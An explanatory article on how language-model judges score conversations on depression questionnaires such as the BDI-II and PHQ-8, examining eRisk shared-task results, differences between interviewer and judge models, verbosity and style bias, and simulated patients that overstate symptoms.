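# Length, style and model effects when a language model scores dialogues on a clinical questionnaire

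## Questionnaires, dialogues and language-model judges

Depression questionnaires turn a person's report of recent symptoms into a score. Clinicians use the score to track treatment, and researchers use it to compare groups. A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, can produce a similar score by reading the transcript of a conversation and filling in the questionnaire for one of the speakers. This method is inexpensive and easy to repeat, but the score can also change for reasons unrelated to symptoms.

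Suppose a team wants to know whether one of two chatbots talks more like a depressed person than the other. An interviewer asks both the same questions, and a language model scores each transcript on the Beck Depression Inventory. Chatbot A scores 22, in the range for moderate depression, and chatbot B scores 14, in the range for mild depression. Chatbot A has also written twice as much. The two totals alone don't show why A scored higher. Its longer replies may describe more symptoms, in which case the higher total is right. Both chatbots may instead describe the same symptoms, with the extra text raising A's ratings. The gap may also be due to chance, and a second round of interviews might reverse it.

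A model that scores text is usually called a judge. The speaker is the party whose words the judge scores, and the interviewer asks the questions. Sometimes one model is both interviewer and judge.

### The questionnaires

The current Beck inventory, the BDI-II, dates from 1996 and revises a questionnaire that the psychiatrist Aaron Beck and his colleagues published in 1961. It has 21 items, each about a symptom such as sadness, pessimism, guilt, crying, changes in sleep or appetite, or loss of interest in sex. For every item, the respondent picks one of four statements, scored from 0 to 3. *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025* (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the statements for the Sadness item, which are "I do not feel sad" (0), "I feel sad much of the time" (1), "I am sad all the time" (2) and "I am so sad or unhappy that I can't stand it" (3). The item scores add up to a total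 between 0 and 63.

BDI-II respondents report their own symptoms over the past two weeks. The score measures severity and is not a diagnosis. *Lower Daily Walking Volume and Less Walking at Intermediate and Higher Cadences*, a study of older women with clinician-diagnosed depression, used the BDI-II only to quantify current symptoms.

Four severity bands make the total easier to interpret, but two sets of bands are in use. *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026* (Gong and Guecha, 2026) gives the conventional bands for the BDI-II. The organisers' notes for eRisk 2025, a shared task in which research teams interviewed simulated patients, give lower thresholds for mild and moderate depression and a higher one for severe depression.

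| Category | Usual BDI-II bands | Bands in the eRisk 2025 notes |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 0–13 | 0–9 |
| Mild | 14–19 | 10–18 |
| Moderate | 20–28 | 19–29 |
| Severe | 29–63 | 30–63 |

The eRisk bands match those that the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Beck Depression Inventory* page lists for the original 1961 questionnaire, so the notes appear to combine the newer items with the older cut-offs. The older and newer cut-offs classify totals of 10 to 13, 19 and 29 differently. *TalkDep* (Wang, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelve simulated patients of eRisk 2025. Two of them, Ethan at 12 points and Gabriel at 13, count as mildly depressed under the eRisk bands but minimally depressed under the usual ones. Readers therefore need to know which bands were used to interpret the share of patients that a system put in the right category.

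Much of the research on real interviews uses another instrument, the Patient Health Questionnaire. Its eight-item version, the PHQ-8, covers loss of interest, depressed mood, sleep, fatigue, appetite, low self-worth, concentration and psychomotor disturbance (moving or speaking unusually slowly, or restlessness) (*HiMA-MDD*, 2026). The PHQ-9 adds an item on thoughts of death or self-harm. Both ask how often each symptom occurred over the past two weeks and score the answer from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). The maximum total is 24 on the PHQ-8 and 27 on the PHQ-9. On either version, 10 or more is the standard threshold for further assessment. *Evaluating the Efficacy of AI-Based Interactive Assessments Using Large Language Models* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists finer bands for the PHQ-9, with moderate symptoms starting at 10, moderately severe at 15 and severe at 20. *HiMA-MDD*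 cites a meta-analysis that found the two versions screen about equally well.

Unlike all of these, the Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS) is filled in by a clinician, who interviews the patient and rates ten items from 0 to 6, for a total of up to 60. Stuart Montgomery and Marie Åsberg designed it in 1979 to detect changes during treatment better than the older Hamilton scale, which clinicians also fill in. It has separate items for the sadness the patient reports and the sadness the clinician can observe.

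### What the judge does

Some systems closely follow the paper questionnaire. Jin and colleagues built a chatbot around a seven-item short version of the BDI-II. It asks a fixed list of questions about each item. For self-criticalness, it asks whether the person is more self-critical than before, blames themselves for shortcomings, and worries about being at fault when something bad happens. People answer in their own words, and the chatbot matches their combined answer to the closest of the item's four statements, which are scored from 0 to 3. Because it asks about every item, the chatbot always has an answer to score.

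More often the judge receives a finished conversation. In Lin (2026), *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, the prompt (the text given to the model) begins with one sentence explaining what the transcript is, followed by the transcript and an instruction. The plainest instruction asks the model to complete the PHQ-8 on the participant's behalf, using only the interview. Another version asks it to act as an experienced psychiatrist. The prompt ends with the labelled answer options and a single item. The model answers each of the eight items separately, with the same transcript and instruction each time, and a program adds up the scores.

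There is more than one way to read a model's answer to an item. A model assigns a probability to each option before it produces any text. Lin recorded these probabilities and used the most likely option in some configurations and the probability-weighted average in others. If a model puts half its probability on 1 point and half on 2, the weighted average is 1.5. Lin also tried skipping the items and asking for the total directly.

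Miyaguchi, Guecha and colleagues (2025), in *DS@GT at eRisk 2025*, used a single prompt to make the same model conduct the interview and, after every turn, return a structured record with scores for all 21 BDI-II items and a total. This is convenient, but the models often added the scores incorrectly. The stated total equalled the sum of the model's own item scores in only 23% of responses for the weakest of four models and 61% for the best, with an average discrepancy of roughly 1 to 3 points. These were models of early 2025, and newer ones may well add better. Still, there is no reason to have a language model calculate the total when a line of code can do it reliably.

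### When the speaker never answered the items

A person who fills in the BDI-II answers all 21 items. Many of these items never come up in a conversation, but the judge still has to score all 21.

*EviDial* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a transcript lacks the evidence needed to rate a symptom. It used the dialogues of 343 people, some from Chinese psychiatric interviews and most from English interviews about distress, and checked eight symptoms for each person. In 82.8% of the resulting 2,744 cases, the transcript did not contain enough to call the symptom present or absent. It contained no usable evidence in 42.6% of cases and only part of what a rating would need in 40.2%. The evidence was sufficient in 74.1% of the cases from the psychiatric interviews, but in only 1.9% of those from the English ones. The interviews also differ in language and questionnaire, so the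 format may not explain the whole difference. A panel of three language models classified the cases, and it agreed with human annotators on 76.5% of a sample of 120. That is enough agreement to trust the broad pattern, but not the exact percentages.

A judge can easily confuse silence with denial. A speaker who says their sleep is fine gives evidence for a 0 on the sleep item, but a judge may well give the same 0 to a speaker who never mentions sleep, or infer a higher score from a generally gloomy conversation. Either choice can be defended, and the total depends on which rule the prompt sets. Some set-ups make silence more likely by ruling out direct questions. *SINAI at eRisk@CLEF 2025* (2025) prints the prompt for one such set-up, in which a model interviewed a simulated patient to work out whether it showed signs of depression. The prompt warned against asking outright, because the patient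 was designed to evade the question.

Dialogues also lack the questionnaire's two-week window, because people don't always say when a symptom occurred. Xu and colleagues give the example of someone who mentions terrible insomnia in college, which is a real symptom but irrelevant to the past fortnight. Another speaker reports bad sleep this week and then corrects it to last month, so the report no longer counts as evidence. PHQ scores also depend on the number of days a symptom was present, and "I've been sleeping badly" could mean three nights or twelve.

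Finally, using a judge turns the BDI-II from a self-report, which records what people choose to state about themselves, into an observer rating, which records what an outside reader concludes from their words. The two need not agree even when all the raters are human. BDI-II totals correlate at about 0.71 with clinicians' ratings on the Hamilton scale, so each accounts for only about half of the variation in the other. Clinical researchers sometimes collect both for this reason. *Childhood trauma and treatment outcomes in short-term psychodynamic and cognitive behavioral therapy*, for example, treated the self-report as a complement to the clinician's rating. A judge that fills in a BDI-II from a transcript resembles a MADRS rater more than a BDI-II respondent, except that a MADRS rater can watch the patient's face and ask another question. A judge's total can therefore differ from the patient's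 own without being a mistake, and severity bands developed for self-report may not suit the judge's totals.

### Patients, personas and chatbots under test

How well researchers can check a judge depends on who is speaking. A patient's condition exists apart from the dialogue, so the patient can fill in the questionnaire or a clinician can rate them, and either result can serve as a reference score for checking the judge. In Lin's main set, 189 participants completed the PHQ-8 before talking to an animated interviewer, so each interview had a reference score produced without a language model.

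A persona is a simulated patient played by a language model, with a questionnaire score assigned in advance. Wang and colleagues' personas range from Noah, who has 5 points on the BDI-II, to Maria, who has 40. Each profile contains a biography, a total score, a manner of speaking and up to four key symptoms. Four BDI-II items can contribute at most 12 points, so at least 28 of Maria's 40 must come from symptoms not listed as key in her profile.

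Three clinicians set these totals by examining the material that shaped each persona and agreeing on a score, according to Parapar and colleagues. No one filled in a questionnaire. The model may not talk like a person with the assigned score. Two psychologists from outside the design team gave the personas an average of 3.84 out of 5 on the attributes related to depression, which is decent but leaves room for a persona to sound milder or more severe than its score. The method is also somewhat circular, because when Wang and colleagues built the personas, they accepted example conversations only if a second language model's estimate came within five points of the assigned total. Personas that pass such a filter may be easier for a language-model judge to score than real patients are.

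A chatbot under test has no assigned score, and if it starts every conversation afresh, it has no past two weeks to report on. It can still fill in a questionnaire about the present. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) gives language models the original BDI and instructs them to choose the answers that describe their current state. When a judge instead scores a chatbot from its dialogues, the total describes the text and is roughly an estimate of how depressed a person who talked like this would be. For two chatbots, "equal severity" can only mean that their dialogues convey the same symptoms to the same degree, and a tester has to construct dialogues that do so.

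### Bias, random error and real differences

Bias is a difference in scores at equal true severity. The definition is easiest to apply with the total split into three parts:

total = true severity + bias + random error

When two groups of dialogues differ in their average total, the gap includes the difference in bias and any random error left after averaging, as well as the real difference in severity, which is the only part that is a finding about the speakers.

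Random error changes from one run to the next. Gong and Guecha found a clear example among the simulated patients of eRisk 2026. They asked one persona in two sessions whether it had been harder on itself than usual. It denied this in one session and agreed emphatically in the other. Averaging over more interviews reduces this kind of error. With 25 independent dialogues per chatbot, the random error in the average is about a fifth of what it is with one.

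Repeating interviews does not reduce bias. Another of Gong and Guecha's personas had an assigned score of 6, well inside the minimal band. Its score averaged 26.6 over ten interviews with one version of their system and 21.0 over twenty with a version that used a different interviewer. Chance does not explain an error that large over thirty interviews. Gong and Guecha attribute it to personas that deflect questions, so the error may come from the persona or the interviewing as much as from the judge.

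A judge's offset is the average difference between its scores and the reference scores. Lin compares it to a bathroom scale with a misplaced zero, which can still rank people correctly by weight. If a judge adds 4 points to every PHQ-8 total, someone with a true score of 7 gets 11, above the cut-off of 10. The same 4 points don't affect a comparison between two chatbots, because they cancel. Differential bias does distort the comparison, because the offset then differs between the two chatbots' dialogues at equal severity. It is called verbosity bias when the amount of text causes it, and style bias when the wording, tone or formatting does.

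People with more symptoms may have more to tell, so a link between long replies and high totals is not yet evidence of bias. A test for bias has to hold severity fixed. Lin approximated this by checking whether talkative participants screened positive more often than their PHQ-8 totals predicted, and they did. This comes closer to the definition of bias but is still a correlation, and those participants may have had other troubles to talk about that the PHQ-8 does not cover.

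Small scoring differences can create a gap like the one between chatbots A and B. Eight points over 21 items is less than 0.4 points per item. A judge could produce the whole gap by rating eight items one step higher for the wordier chatbot, and none of those scores would look odd to a person checking them one at a time.

At the bottom of the scale, random error can turn into bias. An item score cannot fall below 0, so when the speaker conveys no symptoms, every error raises the total and none cancel out. A judge that wrongly gives one point on one item in five adds about 4 points on average to a BDI-II total that should be 0. Those points may make up most of the score for chatbots that show few symptoms.

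## How the same simulated patients got average totals of 11 and 28

In 2025, four language models interviewed the same twelve simulated patients under the same instructions and scored them on the BDI-II. One model's totals averaged about 28, at the top of the usual moderate range, and another's averaged about 11, in the minimal range. The patients' assigned totals average 20.3, so the first model was roughly 8 points too high and the second roughly 9 points too low. The models may have asked about different things, drawn replies of different lengths, or rated the same words more or less severely.

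### The eRisk 2025 task

The interviews were part of eRisk, a yearly series of shared tasks on detecting health risks from text, held at the CLEF evaluation conference. In the 2025 pilot task, each team's system talked to twelve personas and returned a BDI-II total, a severity band and up to four main symptoms for each. Parapar and colleagues, who organised the task, built the personas with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Three clinical psychologists interviewed the draft personas, and the organisers rewrote the prompts in response and finalised them after a second round of interviews. The personas were prompted to answer candidly but briefly and not to diagnose themselves. Teams received no labelled examples and could talk to a persona for as long as they liked.

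Wang and colleagues list the assigned totals, three in each of the task's severity bands: 5, 6 and 7 (minimal); 12, 13 and 15 (mild); 22, 23 and 28 (moderate); and 35, 38 and 40 (severe).

The main accuracy measure is the ADODL, short for "average difference between overall depression levels". Despite the name, a higher value is better. For each persona, the organisers calculate

(63 − |assigned total − estimated total|) / 63

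and then average the results. To turn an ADODL back into points, subtract it from 1 and multiply by 63. The best run of 2025 scored 0.93, which is an average error of 0.07 × 63, or about 4.4 points. The depression category hit rate is the share of personas that a system put in the correct band. With twelve personas, each one is worth about 8 percentage points. The run with the smallest error placed seven of the twelve correctly, and another run by the same team placed eight. A third measure, the symptom hit rate, is the share of a persona's main symptoms that the system named. No run got above 0.29.

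ADODL values look more impressive than they are. A system that skipped the interviews and gave every persona a total of 20 would be wrong by 10.7 points on average, for an ADODL of 0.83. Seven of the thirteen official runs did no better, though the comparison is a little unfair because no team knew that 20 was a good guess. ADODL also leaves out the direction of the error. A system that is always 9 points too high and one that is always 9 points too low both get 0.86. The official results therefore cannot show whether one system rates more severely than another, which requires the average totals.

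### One prompt, four models

Miyaguchi and colleagues, a Georgia Institute of Technology team that competes as DS@GT, reported these averages. They gave the same prompt to four models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-4o. The prompt asked for a warm conversation that covered the BDI-II topics without mentioning depression directly and ended after about ten turns. Each model both interviewed the personas and scored the conversations. The personas ran inside ChatGPT, which offered no way to connect another program, so team members copied every message back and forth by hand. The number of turns implies that each model interviewed each persona once.

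The team counted words by splitting the text at spaces. Its paper gives one average total for the two Gemini models together.

| Interviewer and judge | Average BDI-II total | Interviewer's words per turn | Persona's words per reply | Turns per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 28 | 169 | 222 | 11.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | about 22 (both Gemini models) | 40 | 141 | 10.0 |
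| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 22 (both Gemini models) | 101 | 149 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o | about 11 | 74 | 137 | 11.0 |

Miyaguchi and colleagues suspected that 22 was closest to the truth, though they had no access to the assigned totals when they wrote. The assigned average is 20.3, so their guess was a good one. But an average close to the right value is weak evidence of accuracy, because a judge that gave all twelve personas a 22 would have the same average. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the averages include scores from early turns, when a model had very little dialogue to score. If they do, the final totals may have been closer to 20.3 or further from it than the averages suggest.

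Chance is unlikely to explain the 17-point gap between the average totals for Claude and GPT-4o. If repeated interviews of one persona gave totals with a standard deviation of 6 points, the difference between two models' averages over twelve personas would have a standard error of about 2.4 points. There was some noise, since ChatGPT sometimes offered two very different versions of a persona's reply and a team member had to choose one.

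Arithmetic errors don't explain the gap either. The models often added up their own item scores incorrectly, but the average discrepancy was 2.6 points for GPT-4o and 1.3 for Claude. Even if all the errors had lowered GPT-4o's totals and raised Claude's, they would account for about 4 of the 17 points.

Nothing in the models' output indicated that their scores might be off. GPT-4o reported an average confidence of 0.90 and Claude 0.96. The severity label that a model chose accounted for 91% of the variation in its totals, which Miyaguchi and colleagues took as a sign of reliability. But this figure shows that the models attached similar labels to similar totals, and a model that added 8 points to every patient's total and chose its labels to match would do equally well.

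### Length explains part of the gap at most

Claude wrote the longest messages and received the longest replies. Miyaguchi and colleagues suggest that the personas matched the length of their replies to the length of the questions. If so, the longer replies could have raised Claude's totals, either by mentioning more symptoms or through verbosity bias.

Results from the other three models give this explanation little support. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote two and a half times as much per turn as Gemini 2.0 Flash and got replies only 8 words longer. GPT-4o wrote nearly twice as much as Flash and got slightly shorter replies. The link between long questions and long replies depends on Claude alone, and Claude's messages may have differed in some other way that encouraged the personas to talk, such as asking several questions at once or offering more sympathy.

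Length also doesn't explain the difference between Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Their replies averaged 141 and 137 words, and GPT-4o had slightly more text to judge over all twelve conversations, about 17,700 words against 17,000. Yet the reported average totals are 22 for the two Gemini models together and 11 for GPT-4o. Flash's own average could be lower than 22, but for it to match GPT-4o's, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have needed an average of about 33, higher than Claude's. Something other than the length of the replies must have produced most of the difference. Length may have contributed to the 6-point gap between Claude and the Gemini models, because their replies differed by 70 to 80 words.

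Two other causes are possible, and this experiment can't separate them because the interviewer, the replies and the judge all changed whenever the team changed the model. GPT-4o may have accepted the personas' first answers and moved on, in which case its transcripts contained fewer symptoms and its low totals fairly reflected those transcripts. Or GPT-4o may have rated the same kind of statement lower than Claude would have. Separating the two causes requires a crossed design, in which every judge scores every interviewer's transcripts.

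The item scores have the same problem, although they indicate where the models differed. Miyaguchi and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the four models' scores for each item. It was highest for appetite (0.70), agitation (0.68), worthlessness (0.67), indecisiveness (0.65) and past failure (0.62). It was close to zero for loss of interest in sex (0.04), suicidal thoughts (0.05) and punishment feelings (0.08).

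Miyaguchi and colleagues attribute the near-perfect agreement on those last items to the symptoms being unambiguous in conversation. A simpler explanation is that the conversations seldom covered them. The prompt discouraged probing sensitive subjects, and if a persona's sex life never comes up, all four models will probably score that item 0. In that case the agreement isn't evidence of how well the models judge, and the 17-point gap has to come from the other 18 items, at an average of nearly one point per item.

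### Changing the interviewer and keeping the judge

Two other sets of results come closer to isolating the interviewer's effect. The first is from the SINAI team at the University of Jaén, which won the 2025 pilot. *SINAI at eRisk@CLEF 2025* describes a system that used one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, as the interviewer and another as the judge. The judge's prompt was the same in all three runs. It replaced the BDI-II statements with a general scale from "not at all" to "severely", and had the model give a 0 to any symptom it couldn't score from the conversation.

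The three runs differed only in the interviewer's manner. In the first, the interviewer responded with empathy, told a short invented personal story and then asked its question. In the second, it offered empathy without the story, and in the third it asked only the question. The average errors in the official results were about 5.0, 4.4 and 7.6 points respectively. The team's own results table swaps the figures for the first two runs, so it is unclear which empathetic version did better, but the bare questions did worst in both tables.

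With the judge fixed, a difference of about 3 points must come from the conversations or from chance. Chance is plausible because 3 points across twelve personas is 36 points in total, which two badly misjudged personas could produce. The team published errors but no average totals, so it is also unclear whether the totals were too high or too low. Bare questions may have drawn out fewer symptoms and left more items at 0, making the totals too low, but nobody has reported whether they did.

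The second set of results comes from eRisk 2026, which had twenty new personas. CLEF's *eRisk* page describes them as models that were fine-tuned on diverse user histories and that teams could download and run themselves. This removed many of the problems with ChatGPT and made the personas' replies more uniform. Xynder's *erisk26-task1-patient-00-adapter* reproduces the setup for one persona. The fixed prompt specifies a natural speaking style with short answers and hesitations, and the sample code cuts off each reply at 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The organisers counted any change to the prompt as cheating. The measures were the same as in 2025, plus versions of the two hit rates that penalise long conversations.

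Gong and Guecha, the DS@GT entrants that year, first used a single model as both interviewer and judge, as their predecessors had. Repeated interviews of the same persona gave substantially different totals, and the model sometimes used up its turns on a few symptoms. They therefore split the roles between two instances of OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, one to ask the questions and one to judge. Later they kept the judge and replaced the interviewer with Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, which cut the cost per persona from about $8 to $2. They ran both versions on 14 personas.

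| Persona | Mean total, Gemma interviewer | Mean total, GPT-5-nano interviewer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 31.8 | 35.0 | −3.2 |
| 8 | 30.2 | 34.2 | −4.0 |
| 9 | 20.6 | 22.0 | −1.4 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 23.9 | −8.5 |
| 11 | 20.0 | 22.5 | −2.5 |
| 12 | 24.4 | 28.3 | −3.9 |
| 13 | 32.5 | 34.9 | −2.4 |
| 14 | 35.2 | 33.0 | +2.2 |
| 15 | 39.6 | 36.6 | +3.0 |
| 16 | 33.9 | 32.5 | +1.4 |
| 17 | 8.0 | 6.3 | +1.7 |
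| 18 | 12.0 | 7.5 | +4.5 |
| 19 | 8.4 | 8.0 | +0.4 |
| 20 | 21.0 | 26.6 | −5.6 |

The totals were lower with Gemma for 8 of the 14 personas. The mean difference is about −1.3 points, with a rough 95% interval from −3.4 to +0.8, so the overall effect could be zero. Individual personas' totals moved up or down by about 3.2 points on average. Some of that is random error, since the means are based on only 10 interviews per persona with GPT-5-nano and 20 with Gemma.

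The two versions differed in more than the interviewer. Gemma's first totals were clearly too low, and Gong and Guecha added several components to compensate. Part of the questioning now followed a prepared tree of 12 opening questions and 17 follow-ups. When a symptom never came up, the system could also fill in its score from related symptoms if those had high scores, which can only raise totals. The −1.3 points were measured with these additions in place, so swapping the interviewer alone would probably have made a bigger difference.

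The table also shows that the totals with Gemma were lower for every persona from 7 to 13 and higher for every persona from 14 to 19. The organisers released the personas week by week, and Gong and Guecha acknowledge that both versions kept changing during that time. A change to one of the versions around persona 14 would explain the switch at least as well as anything about Gemma. Severity doesn't explain it, since personas 7, 8 and 13 had totals similar to those of 14, 15 and 16.

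Persona 10 best illustrates how an interviewer can change a total. In Gong and Guecha's submitted run with the GPT-5-nano interviewer, the total was 23 and the main symptoms were pessimism, guilt, self-dislike and self-criticalness. In the two Gemma runs, the totals were 20 and 16, and the main symptoms were poor sleep, fatigue, low energy and trouble concentrating. Gong and Guecha conclude that Gemma took physical complaints at face value and didn't ask about the feelings behind them. The judge then had no evidence about guilt or self-dislike to score. Two interviewers can get different totals for the same speaker by asking about different symptoms, even if the judge is unbiased and reads both transcripts perfectly.

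### A closer total can come from a worse interview

The cheaper Gemma version did better in the official results. Its best run had an ADODL of 0.906, which is an average error of 5.9 points, compared with 0.884 and 7.3 points for the run with the GPT-5-nano interviewer. Gong and Guecha conclude that a weaker model can do the interviewing if the surrounding software gives it enough guidance.

Gemma's totals may also have been closer to the assigned ones because it missed some symptoms, which would offset scores that were otherwise too high. Gong and Guecha name five personas whose severity both versions overestimated (8, 9, 12, 13 and 20), and Gemma's mean total was lower for all five. The symptom hit rate is also consistent with this explanation. It was 25% with GPT-5-nano and 19% in the Gemma run with the best ADODL, although the other Gemma run also reached 25%. Choosing an interviewer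 by ADODL alone could therefore favor one whose omissions happen to cancel the judge's overestimates. With a different judge, or with speakers who volunteer less, the same interviewer could make the totals too low.

Comparing teams doesn't show that longer interviews are more accurate either. Gong and Guecha report the following figures for their own team and four others. The error is from each team's best run, and the message figures cover only what the system wrote.

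| Team | Messages per conversation | Characters per message | ADODL | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pjmathematician | 6.0 | 109 | 0.925 | 4.7 |
| DS@GT | 11.5 | 210 | 0.906 | 5.9 |
| SINAI | 4.4 | 243 | 0.899 | 6.4 |
| UNED-GELP | 10.7 | 114 | 0.897 | 6.5 |
| Awakened | 5.3 | 84 | 0.880 | 7.5 |

The team with the smallest error wrote about a quarter as much per conversation as DS@GT. Awakened wrote even less and had the largest error of the five. The teams used different scoring methods as well as different interviewers, so we can't tell from the table how asking more questions would affect any one team's results.

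### How far to trust the assigned totals

All these errors assume that a persona talks like someone with its assigned total, and persona 20 gives reason to doubt that. Its assigned total was 6, but the submitted runs gave it 28 with the GPT-5-nano interviewer and an average of 20 with Gemma. The deflected questions that Gong and Guecha blame don't fully explain this. Symptoms without evidence normally count as 0, so a persona that avoids a subject should get a lower total. For the total to reach 28, either the persona described symptoms it wasn't supposed to have or the judge inferred them from evasive answers. The same judge could produce low totals, since it gave personas 17 to 19 averages between 6 and 12.

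*The Average Patient* (2026) provides independent evidence that simulated patients overstate their symptoms. In its experiment, 17 language models filled in questionnaires as patients of a stated severity. On the PHQ-9, models playing a mildly depressed patient had a median total of 12, although the mild band ends at 9. The medians for moderate, moderately severe and severe depression were 17, 21 and 25, and the first two are also above their bands. The models reported almost every symptom at a middling level. At totals between 15 and 24, they answered "not at all" to at most 4.5% of the items, while real people with the same totals did so for 10 to 15%.

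The problem also appeared in interviews. An assessment system placed only a quarter of the simulated patients in the severity band they had been told to portray, and about half when they worked from a real person's symptom profile. The experiments also included the twelve personas of eRisk 2025, whose profiles contain much more than a severity level. More detailed personas like these reduced the pattern but didn't remove it.

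Some apparent overestimation by a judge may therefore be an accurate reading of a persona that talks as if it were more depressed than intended. This could partly explain Claude's average of 28, in which case GPT-4o's average of 11 was even further off than the assigned totals suggest. The evidence is less direct for the 2026 personas, which learned their behaviour through fine-tuning rather than simply following a description. The uncertainty doesn't affect the 17-point difference between Claude and GPT-4o, because both models interviewed the same twelve personas.

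The order of the personas is more reliable than their exact totals. Wang and colleagues had four open models read the personas' conversations in pairs and pick the more depressed speaker. The best model agreed with the assigned totals in 86% of the 66 pairs and the worst in 76%. Mistakes often involved Marco, whose assigned total was 38. Some models ranked him below Linda (28) or Laura (23), perhaps because his conversations didn't show clearly enough how depressed he was. A judge can evidently rank most of these personas correctly and still be off by 8 or 9 points on the average total.

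### Newer interviewers

Newer models have replaced all four that DS@GT tested in 2025, so the average totals of 28, 22 and 11 can't be used to predict how a current model would score the same personas. Recent models still differ a good deal as interviewers. In *DIPSY* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2026), five models interviewed the same 345 simulated patients, who had 23 psychiatric disorders between them. The models had to reach a diagnosis, so there are no questionnaire totals to compare.

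The design deals with one of the problems in the 2025 experiment by preventing a long or sympathetic message from drawing out extra symptoms by itself. For each question, the software works out which entry in the patient's hidden profile the interviewer is asking about and passes only that entry to the model that writes the reply. If no entry matches, the patient expresses uncertainty or denies the symptom. Differences in the evidence collected therefore come mainly from what the interviewer asks and when it stops.

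With OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Terra playing the patients, Gemini 3.8 Flash collected 67% of the evidence needed to support the diagnosis it gave, in an average of 7.3 turns. Claude Sonnet 5 collected 69% in 8.4 turns, and GPT 5.4 collected 73% in 15.1. Two open models collected less, with Qwen3 235B reaching 58% in 11.5 turns and Llama 3.3 70B reaching 63% in 19.4, close to the limit of 20. If a judge filled in a questionnaire from such transcripts and gave 0 to every symptom without evidence, the missing evidence could lower the totals more for some interviewers than for others.

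The model playing the patient also affected the results. When Shin and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro for both the patients and the evaluation, GPT 5.4 stopped after 10.6 turns instead of 15.1 and collected slightly less evidence (70%). Claude Sonnet 5 also stopped earlier, after 6.9 turns, but collected slightly more evidence (72%).

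## How the length and style of replies change a score

Chatbots differ greatly in how much they write. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, gave 76 models 304 prompts that needed only a few words or a single line of code, and counted the characters each model wrote beyond a minimal answer. The median excess varied about tenfold between models. Two chatbots given the same interview will therefore rarely produce transcripts of the same length.

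Longer replies may get a higher total because they mention more symptoms (disclosure) or because their length or style itself affects the judge model's scoring (verbosity bias or style bias). When two speakers are compared, disclosure can raise the wordier one's total even if the judge reads both transcripts perfectly. Better questions can even out how much the speakers disclose, but they don't change how length and style affect the judge's scoring.

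### Longer replies disclose more

Suppose the judge gives 0 to every symptom that the speaker doesn't mention and scores all the others correctly. The expected total is then

expected total = sum over all items of p(L) × true item score

where p(L) is the chance that L words from the speaker reveal the symptom. A simple choice for p, the same for every item, is

p(L) = 1 − exp(−L / 1500)

This curve assumes that each further word is equally likely to bring up a symptom that hasn't come up yet. The 1,500 is illustrative, not estimated from data. A symptom then has a 63% chance of coming up within 1,500 words and an 81% chance within 2,500. A speaker with a true total of 24 would get 24 × 0.632 = 15.2 points from the shorter transcript and 24 × 0.811 = 19.5 from the longer one. The totals differ by 4.3 points even though the speaker is equally depressed in both transcripts and the judge has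 scored every symptom mentioned correctly.

The gap grows with severity. The same 1,000 extra words would add nothing for a speaker without symptoms, 1.4 points for one with a true total of 8, and 7.2 points for one with a true total of 40. The gap shrinks as transcripts get longer. Going from 5,000 to 6,000 words would add only 0.4 points for the speaker with a true total of 24.

Real conversations probably level off similarly, because people repeat themselves. *MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested models that converse by voice and measured how much of each turn was new information. This density score fell from 98.8 in the first turn to 77.5 in the third for GPT-4o Realtime, and from 81.3 to 69.6 for human speakers.

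Using one curve for all 21 items is a simplification, since people are likely to volunteer poor sleep sooner than a loss of interest in sex. If half of the 24 points belong to symptoms that come up quickly, whose curve uses 750 instead of 1,500, and half to symptoms that come up slowly, whose curve uses 3,000, the two totals become 15.1 and 18.4. The gap shrinks only slightly.

The formula also helps interpret the eRisk 2025 interviews, in which Claude's totals averaged 28 and GPT-4o's averaged 11. The personas wrote about 2,550 words per conversation with Claude and about 1,500 with GPT-4o, close to the lengths in the example. Their assigned totals averaged 20.3, for which the formula predicts averages of roughly 16.5 and 12.8. On these assumptions, disclosure explains less than 4 of the 17 points between the two models. Disclosure alone never raises a total above the true one, so something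 else must have added points to Claude's average, such as personas that overstated their symptoms or a judge that rated severely.

### Scoring symptoms that never come up

All of this depends on scoring unmentioned symptoms as 0, which judges don't do consistently unless the prompt tells them to. One of the five instructions Lin tested told the judge to rate only symptoms the participant explicitly reported and to answer "Not at all" for any symptom the interview didn't cover. Compared with the other four, it lowered the median share of participants who screened positive by 27 percentage points, and by 31 points in a second set of interviews. Without the rule, judges evidently gave points for symptoms that participants hadn't clearly reported. The instruction also told the judge not to speculate, so part of the drop may come from symptoms that participants only hinted at.

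If the judge guesses, the effect of length can change or even reverse. Suppose the judge gives 1 point to every item that the transcript doesn't settle and the correct score to the rest. Here p(L) is the chance that the transcript settles an item, whether by showing that the symptom is present or that it is absent.

| True total | Score for unmentioned items | Expected total, 1,500 words | Expected total, 2,500 words | Change |
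|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 15.2 | 19.5 | +4.3 |
| 24 | 1 | 22.9 | 23.4 | +0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | +0.9 |
| 5 | 1 | 10.9 | 8.0 | −2.9 |

For the speaker with a total of 24, guessing nearly removes the effect of length, because the speaker's average item score, 1.14, is close to the guess. For the speaker with a total of 5, extra words lower the score by replacing guesses with evidence that the symptoms are absent. If two chatbots both show few symptoms, a judge that guesses this way would rate the wordier one as healthier.

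Another option is to leave unmentioned items blank and scale up the rest, which assumes that the missing items have the same average score. This works only if the mentioned items are typical of all 21, but people mostly bring up problems they have. For example, a speaker might have 2 points on each of 12 items and 0 on the other nine, but describe only six of the 12 symptoms and add that their appetite is fine. Those seven items give 12 points, which scales up to 36, 12 points above the true total of 24. Scoring the blanks as 0 gives a total of 12, which is 12 points too low.

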